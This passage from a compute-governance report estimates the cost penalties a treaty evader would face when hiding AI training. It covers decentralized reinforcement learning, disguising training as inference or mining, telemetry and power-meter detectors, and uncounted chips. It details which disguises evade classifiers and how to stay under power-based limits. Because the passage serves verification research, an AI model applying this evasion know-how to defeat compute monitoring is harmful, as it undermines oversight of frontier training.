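Software then scores the attempts, for example by checking a math answer or running tests on code. GRPO, the method used in this run, subtracts the average score for the problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25 (some versions also divide by the spread of the scores). In the update stage, the chips run forward and backward passes on the attempts and adjust the weights to make the above-average ones more likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, the differences are zero and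 the model learns nothing from that problem.

Updating the model needs the same gradient exchanges as pretraining. Generation, like other inference, needs much less traffic because each site only downloads the latest weights and sends back text. The 4,096 attempts in one round, at 10,000 tokens each, would total about 160 megabytes, while the weights are 62 gigabytes. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that throughput grew in proportion to the number of inference servers once each server ran independently.

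Generating text also needs only about an eighth as much memory per parameter as training, so a site can run a model several times larger than any it could train.

### How much of the compute goes to generation

Generation accounts for a much larger share of chip-hours than of operations. An update takes three times as many operations per token as generation, so generation is a quarter of all operations if the trainer uses every attempt once. But the chips generate each attempt one token at a time and spend much of that time reading weights from memory, so Epoch AI expects generation to take more GPU-hours than the backward pass. Developers also discard attempts that carry no signal, which adds to generation's share because those attempts are generated but never used in an update.

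In INTELLECT-2, inference used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, or 80 to 82% of the total. If this ratio counts operations performed, the inference chips generated at least 12 tokens for each one used in training, and the developers discarded most attempts. Otherwise, the ratio reflects the chips' capacity.

Other set-ups give generation a smaller share. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) used eight A100 chips to generate attempts and four H100s to train on them. They count two A100s as one H100 for this work, so generation had half the computing capacity. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to rise as models move to harder problems, where fewer attempts succeed.

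### Runs spread over several sites

Prime Intellect ran INTELLECT-2's updates on one trusted cluster and generated attempts on more than 800 other nodes, by Epoch AI's count. Sending new weights to all of those nodes took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main experiment, the nodes then needed about 29 minutes to produce enough checked attempts for an update, and the update took 21 minutes. It therefore took about 43 minutes to get from new weights to a full batch, roughly as long as two updates. The developers kept the training chips busy almost constantly by training on attempts from weights two versions old.

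The finished model, INTELLECT-2, scored 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. It gained 1.7 points on a coding test and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Nobody ran the same training in one data centre, so we can't work out the penalty from these scores. The scores may also overstate the model's ability. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they say it is unclear whether decentralization was the cause.

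The successor, INTELLECT-3, is a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Prime Intellect trained it centrally on up to 512 H200 chips, so this run does not test how distance between chips affects training either.

Ruan and colleagues provide the best measurement of lost throughput. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in the United States and generated the attempts in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. When they sent the full weights after every update, throughput was 59 to 90% below that of a single data centre, which means 2.4 to 10 times the chip-hours.

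Ruan and colleagues' own system sends only the weights that changed. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in such small steps that, at the 16-bit precision used for generation, only about 1% of them change in a typical update. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut each transfer from 15.6 gigabytes to 202 megabytes without losing any information. Throughput was 1.3 to 8.9% below that of a single data centre, which means the same work would take at most 1.10 times as many chip-hours. The single-data-centre throughput was calculated rather than measured. Ruan and colleagues took the timings of their own runs and replaced the long-distance transfers with fast local ones. Spreading generation over four regions instead of one reduced the system's throughput by 13.7%.

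The scattered chips also produced 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster. The upper figure is partly due to providers renting out clusters in blocks of eight chips, so the comparison used the price of 16 H100s although the job needed the equivalent of 12. Even so, an evader who can rent cheap scattered chips may face no financial penalty for this part of the work.

At least one company openly spreads generation over several regions. According to Ruan and colleagues, the coding company Cursor trained Composer 2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using three GPU regions because no single region had enough capacity. Cursor would have had little reason to do this if the losses were large. However, its regions presumably had better links than an evader's sites would.

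### How old the weights may be

While new weights are in transit, the generating sites keep producing attempts with the old ones. The trainer then learns from attempts that its current model might not have made. Researchers disagree about how old the weights can get before this harms learning.

Before INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four updates. Its average score on the training problems rose just as it did without any delay. Ruan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 800 updates and then gave it separate tests:

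| Delay | Math500 | AIME 2024 (16 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| 2 updates | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| 4 updates | 89.0% | 63.0% |

The drop on AIME amounts to only about three problems, because the test has just 30. On Math500, a delay of four updates did no worse than a delay of two. One team measured performance on training problems and the other on new problems, and a model can keep improving on the first while getting worse on the second. Each team also had a system to promote. INTELLECT-2 relied on a two-update delay, and AuroraRL's selling point is that it needs only one. Neither experiment gives a compute multiplier, because neither team measured how much extra training would close a gap in performance.

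Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Jaghouar and colleagues found that training stayed stable in their smaller models but became increasingly unstable in both of their 32-billion-parameter models. They did not test whether a longer delay makes this worse.

Developers who train openly also accept old weights, because otherwise chips would sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. Epoch AI puts the usual delay at two to five updates. *RollArt* (2025) reports a week-long run with a limited delay on 3,000 GPUs, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system that limits the influence of tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. An evader's penalty therefore includes only the harm from the extra delay its slow links cause. *ECHO-2* (2026) lets the developer set the maximum delay and gives a rule for how many generating chips are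 needed to keep the trainer busy.

### A worked example

Suppose generation takes 80% of the compute in an open run and updating takes 20%. The evader generates attempts at scattered sites without any loss but needs three times the compute for the updates:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The evader needs 40% more compute than the open run. Scoring is left out because checking an answer usually costs little, although tasks in which the model operates software can need a lot of ordinary computing. Other assumptions give very different totals:

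| Assumption | Generation | Updating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site can do all the updating | 0.8 × 1 | 0.2 × 1 | 1.0 |
| Basic example | 0.8 × 1 | 0.2 × 3 | 1.4 |
| Generation is half of the compute | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 3 | 2.0 |
| Generation is a quarter of the compute | 0.25 × 1 | 0.75 × 3 | 2.5 |
| Each update teaches the model a third as much | 0.8 × 3 | 0.2 × 3 | 3.0 |

The penalty for a small run could be close to 1.0. One unregistered site with 16 H100s can hold a model of up to 80 billion parameters for training, so the evader doesn't have to split the updates between sites. At four generating chips per training chip, however, that site can use only 64 more H100s for generation. All 80 chips would need about a year to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of their rated speed, and generation usually runs well below that speed. For a bigger or faster run, the evader has to split the updates.

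The last row is the most important objection to the figure of 1.4. The basic example assumes that the extra compute for updating requires no extra attempts, which is reasonable if the training chips are just waiting for data. But much of the loss in low-communication training occurs because the model learns less from each token. If the evader compensates with three times as many updates, and each update needs new attempts, generation also triples and the saving disappears. The evader could train on the same attempts repeatedly, but they would become staler each time. No published experiment has measured the loss from splitting the updates in reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues leave it to future work, and the threefold penalty in the example comes from pretraining.

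### Slow links and weak base models

Generating without a penalty also depends on getting new weights to the sites quickly. On a 100-megabit line, INTELLECT-2's 62 gigabytes would take 83 minutes to arrive, about as long as four updates. If the weights changed as sparsely as in the 8-billion-parameter test, sending only the changes would take about a minute. On the 1-megabit links that Scher and Thiergart proposed for inference pods, the changes would take nearly two hours and the full weights almost six days. A strict limit on incoming data could therefore bring back the penalty on generation, even though generation is a form of inference.

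The evader also needs a good model to start from. A weak model fails every attempt at a hard problem and gets no training signal from it. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, its scores barely improved. They rose significantly once the team kept only problems that the model already solved in some attempts but not most. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which the company gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss after pretraining scored higher after reinforcement learning. If hiding the pretraining run produces a worse model, some of that deficit will remain after reinforcement learning.

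At present an evader can avoid pretraining by downloading a model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, and Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B and GLM-4.5-Air, all released openly by other companies. The draft treaty's lower limit on further training of older models accounts for this. If developers stopped releasing strong models, or the released ones fell far behind, the evader would have to pretrain its own, and the full penalty would apply to that pretraining.

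How much this matters depends on what reinforcement learning adds. Some researchers argue that it mostly makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already find in repeated attempts. If so, an evader can improve reliability with little penalty but still needs pretraining for new abilities. Cursor's Composer 2, however, improved both on average and in the best of several attempts, which suggests that training widened the range of problems it could solve, at least in programming.

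Developers are spending heavily on reinforcement learning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of it on 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. By the 6ND formula, pretraining the same model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly a million chip-hours on chips as fast as the B200 running at 40% of their rated speed. Reflection reports that the model was still improving as the company added compute, with no sign of a plateau. If other developers divide their compute in the same way, a penalty measured only on pretraining will cover a shrinking share of the compute an evader has to hide.

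## Overhead of making training look like other work

An evader who disguises training as permitted work inside a monitored data centre keeps the fast links that scattered sites lack. Researchers have measured how often a verifier detects such disguises, but they know far less about how much the disguises slow training.

### Why disguise slows training

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. The evader can rearrange these operations but can't omit any. To match permitted work that uses fairly little of the chips' arithmetic capacity, it has to train more slowly. For example, if a text-generation service uses 10% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and undisguised training would use 40%, training held to 10% takes four times as long.

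The evader can also dilute the training with permitted work or idle time. If training fills a share f of the machine's time, then

slowdown = 1/f

A machine that spends half its time training takes twice as long to finish a run, and one that spends 5% of its time training takes 20 times as long. These figures leave out any time lost in switching between tasks.

The penalty multiplier for a slowdown of 20 depends on what the machine does during the other 95% of the time. If it does nothing useful, the evader pays for 20 times as many chip-hours as the training needs. If it serves paying customers, the evader wastes very little compute but has to wait 20 times as long or spread the training over 20 times as many machines.

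### Five rounds of disguise and detection

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine signals the chips already report: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Reading these signals doesn't slow the chips or reveal the developer's weights or data.

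Rahman and Tajdari then built a classifier that labels 30-second stretches of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 3.1% of the stretches that contained no training. If those errors were spread evenly, a machine doing no training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. This supports Heim and colleagues' concern about false alarms and suggests that a verifier should judge a machine on days of readings.

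In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. The retrained classifier caught every family it had examples of, but a real evader may use one the verifier has never seen. To test this case, they left one family at a time out of the training data and measured how often the classifier caught it.

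| Round | Class of disguise | Caught by a classifier trained only on honest work | Caught by a classifier trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulating how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
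| 5 | Attacks by an evader who knows the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

The last column is the best guide to how a verifier would do against a new disguise. It may still be too favourable, because the same two researchers devised all the disguises, and the ones left out may resemble the rest. An evader who knows the classifier also has the advantage of moving first. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier in round 5, it caught as few as 6% of the new attacks. A verifier can retrain only after finding examples, which a careful evader won't supply.

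Two things make the 43% detection rate less alarming. First, it comes from light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a finished model, whereas most of the proposed rules target the pretraining of frontier models. Second, a large run lasts for weeks, so the verifier has many thousands of stretches to examine. If the classifier flagged 43% of them, compared with 3% on honest machines, the run would stand out. But errors probably cluster, so some honest services may trigger alarms all day while some disguised runs rarely do.

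The classifier did best on runs across several GPUs, where it could also detect the regular exchanges between chips. This result comes from only four families of disguise on single machines with at most eight GPUs, and none used inside knowledge of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger clusters to be just as distinctive because their chips communicate so much, but they did not test any. They also did not test disguises written in the chip's low-level code or the mixed traffic of a service with many users.

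The biggest assumption is that the counter readings are genuine. An operator that controls its own machines could send the verifier false readings unless the hardware prevents tampering and signs them. Rahman and Tajdari treat such hardware as a condition for their results and leave it to hardware designers.

### Is dilution too expensive?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that, with secure counters, an evader can only dilute the training or pad it with idle time, and that the economics of this are "unviable at frontier scale". They did not test this conclusion, since they measured detection and left the loss of performance to future work. Their argument seems to be that the backward pass uses energy that no disguise can remove, so the evader can hide training only by doing less of it per hour. A frontier run already needs tens of thousands of chips for months. Training at a fraction f of the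 normal rate would multiply that by 1/f, which, on this argument, makes the run unaffordable.

The step about energy is weaker than it looks. Training uses three times as much energy per token as inference, but a power reading measures energy per second. Unless the verifier also knows how many tokens the machine processed, a heavier load of inference could explain the same reading. In Rahman and Tajdari's own measurements on an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups without any training had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. Processing prompts, the stage of inference before a model starts to write, could match training almost exactly. They concluded that a verifier has to look at how the signals change over time. An evader who imitates prompt processing might therefore not have to slow its training much.

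Their padding tests support the conclusion better. These included runs that were idle up to 95% of the time, which makes training up to 20 times slower. The classifier caught 97.6% on average across 11 variants, none of which it had trained on. An evader could accept a very large slowdown and still get caught. The tests do not show how small f would have to be for a run to escape.

Whether the evader can tolerate the slowdown depends on what the chips do the rest of the time. The table shows how many H100s it would take to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, and what the chips would cost at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

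| Share of time spent training | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32,500 | $1 billion |
| 50% | 65,000 | $2 billion |
| 20% | 163,000 | $5 billion |
| 5% | 650,000 | $20 billion |
| 1% | 3.3 million | $100 billion |

Buying 650,000 chips just to hide this run would mean spending $20 billion on a $1 billion job, which few evaders would do. But a company that already used 650,000 chips to serve customers would give up only 5% of its capacity, or about as many chip-hours as an open run would take. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million frontier AI chips to known owners, so the largest owners may well have 650,000 each. The company would still have to store the model on 20 times as many machines and coordinate them, which would add some of the communication losses described earlier.

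Dilution is much cheaper near the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At a 5% share, a 90-day run needs 6,500 chips, which cost about $200 million even if they do nothing useful the rest of the time. The argument therefore applies to a frontier developer with few chips to spare, but not to a company with a large inference business or a state that wants a model just above that limit. The risk of getting caught matters more to those evaders than the cost of the disguise.

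### Imitating scientific work and mining

Some of the disguises in round 2 imitated scientific computing or cryptocurrency mining. A classifier trained only on undisguised work caught 18 to 27% of them, and one trained on other disguises caught 99.1%. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how much slower these runs were.

A verifier could increase the slowdown from this kind of imitation by monitoring more of the chip's activity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that more than 90% of a language model's operations involve matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently on specialised units called tensor cores. Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals do not include tensor-core activity, but other NVIDIA counters measure it. If the verifier monitored those counters, an evader imitating scientific code that does not use tensor cores would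 have to train without them too. The rest of an H100 has a rated speed of 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion 16-bit operations on the tensor cores, so training would be roughly 15 times slower. The evader could avoid most of this slowdown by imitating scientific code that does use tensor cores.

Covert cryptocurrency mining, in which criminals mine on other people's computers, is an older contest between hiding a computation and detecting it. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on processor counters from two laptops. It distinguished mining from tasks such as video calls and games almost perfectly, using samples as short as five seconds. They argued that a miner could escape detection by mining less or by running other computations alongside to blur the pattern, but would earn less either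 way. They assumed that attackers want to maximise profit and won't give up any mining speed, and they did not measure how much evasion would reduce earnings.

Real miners do not always behave like that. Gangwal and colleagues mention miners that stop whenever the victim is using the computer. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) also lists throttling and running other tasks among the weaknesses of detection based on performance readings. These miners can run slowly because someone else pays for the machine and the electricity, much as customers pay for the chips of a company that trains beside its inference service. Delay hurts training more, because a developer has no finished model until the run ends, whereas a miner working at a twentieth of full speed still earns a twentieth of the income.

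### Measuring detection and slowdown together

Most of the missing measurements would be easy to make because Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for every workload. Anyone could rerun the disguised workloads and record tokens processed per second alongside the telemetry. Their runs lasted less than three minutes on average, which is long enough to measure speed but too short to compare the quality of the resulting models.

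A fuller experiment would start with a well-tuned, undisguised run and record the loss it reaches. Researchers would then train the same model to the same loss under each class of disguise, at several strengths. For each run, they would record the chip-hours, the calendar time and how much permitted work the machine completed. The amount of permitted work would show whether the rest of the machine's time was wasted. They would also need to test each disguise on a classifier that was not trained on examples of it, while holding the false-alarm rate on honest machines fixed.

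The result would be a curve of detection rate against penalty multiplier, from which an analyst could read the smallest slowdown that brings the detection rate below, say, 10%. Ideally, a separate team would devise the disguises and be rewarded for speed as well as for escaping detection. Rahman and Tajdari's evaders had no reason to keep training fast, so some of their disguises may be needlessly slow.

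The researchers did measure one overhead of disguise, which was extra power use outside the GPU. On a desktop machine, they compared the GPU's own power readings with a meter at the wall socket. Honest computing work drew 68 to 80 watts outside the GPU, while four families of disguise drew 180 to 230 watts because they kept the CPU busy. The extra electricity would hardly deter anyone, but a wall meter could reveal a disguise that the GPU's counters miss.

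### Monitoring without trusted counters

A verifier who doesn't trust the chip's readings can measure its electric current from outside. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with a probe that took 10 million readings a second, recording 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. His classifier separated training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimizer's weight updates were especially easy to recognise. He then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a classifier trained on the other disguises caught at least 99% of the training. Gargiulo cautions that these four disguises are not a comprehensive test.

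*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a model that flags anything that looks different from the declared work. It is fitted only to recordings of the supply current during that work, so it needs no examples of disguise. One of the disguises tested is training that runs at the same time as declared inference, on capacity the inference leaves spare. If a chip has spare capacity, this disguise could waste very little compute, so the penalty depends on how much hidden work a verifier's measurements would miss.

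Monfared and colleagues designed checks that don't require trusting the GPU or the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the GPU puzzles and times the answers, which arrive late if the GPU is busy with something else. Constant puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work, so the researchers also designed an occasional memory test. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable moments for a result that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer. In their tests, a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the data out of the GPU's memory, which the verifier could detect from the delay.

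To pass the test, an evader has to leave the 60 gigabytes untouched. Monfared and colleagues say this would significantly reduce a hidden model's speed, but they give no figure. An 80-gigabyte H100 would have 20 gigabytes left for training, so at 16 bytes per parameter, a 16-chip site could train a model of about 20 billion parameters instead of 80 billion. The same restriction applies to honest users, so the test suits chips that are supposed to be idle or to run small models. Monfared and colleagues tried it only against inference workloads and have not yet measured how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a hidden run.

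## How much hidden training fits beside declared work

A verifier can limit hidden training without recognising it. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the verifier adds up the declared work it has confirmed, compares the total with what the chips could have done, and checks that too little capacity is left over for a violation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how tightly an electricity meter can limit this leftover capacity. A meter alone does not guarantee any slowdown for the evader, but with all the further restrictions they consider, hidden work can use at most 5.9% of a machine's capacity.

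### From power to hidden operations

A chip's power draw is

P = r × F + P₀

Here F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each operation takes, and P₀ the overhead power the chip draws whether or not it is computing. If the verifier knew r and P₀, it could work out the number of operations from the total energy. But r varies widely. On NVIDIA's A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the most efficient 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the least efficient 32-bit ones. Most of that range comes from the number format, but the values of the numbers also change r by a factor of nearly two, because circuits use energy when bits flip.

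The verifier therefore knows r and P₀ only within a band. It trusts the meter and assumes that the declared work really ran. It can raise an alarm only if the energy exceeds the most that an honest operator could have used, which is the declared work at the top of its band plus the highest overhead. If the declared work actually took less, hidden work can use the difference. Dividing this spare energy by the energy of the cheapest hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations, and dividing again by the machine's peak capacity gives a share:

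hidden share allowed by energy = s × h + b

- h is the share of peak capacity that the declared work uses.
- s is the width of the declared work's energy band divided by the energy of one hidden operation.
- b is the width of the overhead band divided by the power the chip would need to run hidden operations at its peak declared rate.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is free. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the free time has room for (1 − h) × γ. The hidden share β is the smaller of the two limits:

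β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

For declared work in 16-bit numbers on the A100, the energy band runs from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden operations that use the least energy are 8-bit ones, at 0.51 picojoules each, so s is 2.14. They run twice as fast as 16-bit operations, so γ is 2. The overhead band is 41.2 watts wide, which makes b 0.26.

| Capacity used by declared work (h) | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Hidden share β |
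|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Hidden work on an idle machine would soon show up as extra energy, while a fully used machine has a lot of unexplained energy but no free time for hidden work. The peak therefore falls in between, at 42%. β can be greater than 1 because it measures 8-bit hidden operations against the machine's 16-bit capacity.

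The worst case of 1.16 assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, which may not be achievable. To see how much of this an evader could use, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, but only one run in each pair also did hidden work. The largest hidden load that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, with declared work using 21.6%. The true maximum on an A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, at least under the conditions they tested.

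### What it takes to lower the limit

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | 1/β | Slowdown against an open run at 50% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | 0.9 | none guaranteed |
| Also the energy the declared work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Also that hidden work takes as much energy per operation as the model layers they measured | 0.071 | 14 | 7.0 |
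| Also that the chip's overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 17 | 8.5 |

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own chips to see how much energy it should have taken. This narrows the energy band almost to zero, but not completely, because the two sets of chips will not match perfectly. Three other A100s matched the first to within 2 to 3%. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. If the gap were 0.2, as it might be between chips from different makers, β would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

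The verifier also has to know the clock speed of the monitored chips, because voltage rises with clock speed and changes the energy per operation. Otherwise, β stays at about 1 even after the verifier re-runs the work. The chip could report its clock speed securely, the facility could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it, but Kimpson and colleagues say none of these methods is ready. So re-running declared work and reading a power meter would not currently guarantee any slowdown in hidden training.

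The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 assumes that the evader's hidden work takes at least as much energy per operation as running a real language model. The 0.51 picojoule figure comes from multiplying 8-bit zeros, which computes nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also measured a layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. The layer took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy allows only a fifth as many operations. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful work takes this much.

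Their own measurements suggest that training could take less energy. Multiplying 16-bit matrices took at most 2.19 picojoules per operation, including idle power, even with the most demanding numbers. If hidden training took that much, the formula would give a β of about 0.067 instead of 0.059.

The last restriction excludes the very low overhead of a chip that has not yet started work. Even so, about two-thirds of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the verifier could measure overhead directly on site, β would fall to 0.030.

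### From hidden share to penalty

If hidden work can use at most a share β of each machine, a hidden run needs at least 1/β times the machines or the time of a run that uses its machines at full rated speed. When β is 0.059, that is 17 times. But real training never reaches full rated speed. Baker and colleagues note that open training commonly reaches about 50% of it, which lowers the multiple to 8.5. At the 40% assumed for the other examples here, the multiple is 6.8.

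As with diluted training, the penalty is in machines or time and is a poor measure of wasted compute. An open run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for a ban, would need about 820 A100s for 90 days at 50% of peak. At a hidden share of 0.059, the evader would need about 7,000. Many companies could not supply that many, but a large cloud provider could, so a limit of 5.9% would not prevent a run of this size.

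For any set of restrictions, 1/β is a lower bound. β is based on the chip's least demanding operations, at published peak speeds that real programs don't reach, and it includes repeated operations as if each one advanced the training, so real training would fit fewer useful operations into the same energy and time. If the verifier could assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, the worst case would fall from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-running. Kimpson and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable because they don't consider 8-bit integers viable for pretraining a frontier model. It is less safe on newer chips, which also offer the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used.

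Some uncertainties could raise β. Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip model, could not vary its clock speed, and read the energy from the chip's own counter. A reading from a meter on the power feed would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the overhead band. They have no formula for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips.

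An operator could also hide training in the gap between declared and performed operations. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the verifier has to accept that explanation, an operator who repeated nothing could hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other training, five times the amount at which the draft treaty bans a run. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the ratio of performed to declared operations. A strict cap would slow honest training but have little effect on honest inference, which normally repeats nothing.

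### What a record of power over time adds

β uses only total energy. The way power changes over time contains more information, because the chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging data, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility meter and a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With no disguise, it detected at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1%.

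Of eight classes of disguise, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detection program. The strongest version hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the program still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

These results may not apply to the small hidden shares that β allows. In the simulated facility, the main training run used 90% of peak AI power, and a run using 6% would leave a much fainter rhythm. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports that a sensor detected all the training that ran alongside inference on one chip, but that training was set to take at least a quarter of the machine's time.

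### Chips that nobody has counted

A limit on hidden work in monitored machines does not cover chips outside them. Epoch AI has yet to trace 22% of the 20.2 million chips in its count to a specific owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million, or 5% of the total. Knowing a chip's owner does not reveal its location. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to the facilities that house them, although it looked only for large facilities.

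*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a census could fairly easily cover nearly all data-centre chips, because a small number of companies own most of them and export rules require records. The chips the census missed would then matter about as much as consumer chips, but the paper gives no percentage for this forecast. Scher and colleagues consider sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

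The table shows how long a run would take on uncounted chips if each performed like an H100 running at 40% of its rated speed and all were at one site.

| Uncounted chips held by one evader | Share of 20.2 million | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

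The verifier would have to keep any one evader below about 8,000 uncounted chips, or 0.04% of the world's stock, to make a 10²⁶ FLOP run take more than a year. For a 10²⁴ FLOP run, the limit is about 80 chips. No published estimate suggests that a census could be that complete, so the verifier has to rely on the uncounted chips being divided among many owners. If an evader's chips are spread over several sites, any penalty from splitting the run also adds to its training time.

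For a single company or state, the slowdown depends on how many of its chips an open run would have used. If that share is g and a share u of its chips is uncounted, then

slowdown = g / u

as long as g is larger than u. Take a company with 500,000 chips that would use 100,000 of them for an open run. If 5% of its chips are uncounted, it can hide a run on 25,000, which takes four times as long. If the verifier cuts the uncounted share to 1%, the run takes 20 times as long. If it reaches 20%, there is no slowdown.

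### When only part of the work is on uncounted chips

An evader might also combine uncounted chips with hidden work on monitored machines. Suppose an open run would use all the evader's chips at 50% of peak, 5% of those chips are uncounted, and β is 0.059 on the rest. The uncounted chips then supply 5% of the open run's speed, and the monitored ones supply at most 11%. If the work were divided perfectly between them, the hidden run would reach 16% of the open run's speed and take about six times as long.

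Real runs have stages that may not divide so neatly, such as generation and updating in reinforcement learning. If the stages run side by side, the slower one sets the pace:

slowdown = the larger of k / U and (1 − k) / B

Here k is the share of the run's computing done on uncounted chips, U is the speed of those chips compared with the open run, and B is the speed of hidden training on the monitored machines.

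| Share of computing on uncounted chips (k) | Slowdown on uncounted chips | Slowdown on monitored machines | Slowdown of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 31% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 16 | 1.8 | 16 |

When 80% of the computing is on uncounted chips, those chips are the bottleneck, so finding half of them would double the length of the run, while halving β would not delay it. When only 20% is on uncounted chips, the monitored machines are the bottleneck, and finding half of the uncounted chips would lengthen the run by only about an eighth. A verifier that doesn't know how the work is divided can't tell whether a better census or a better meter would slow the evader more. U should include only chips that can do the stage in question, since many consumer cards have too little memory to train a large model.

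## Combining the losses into an estimate for a whole run

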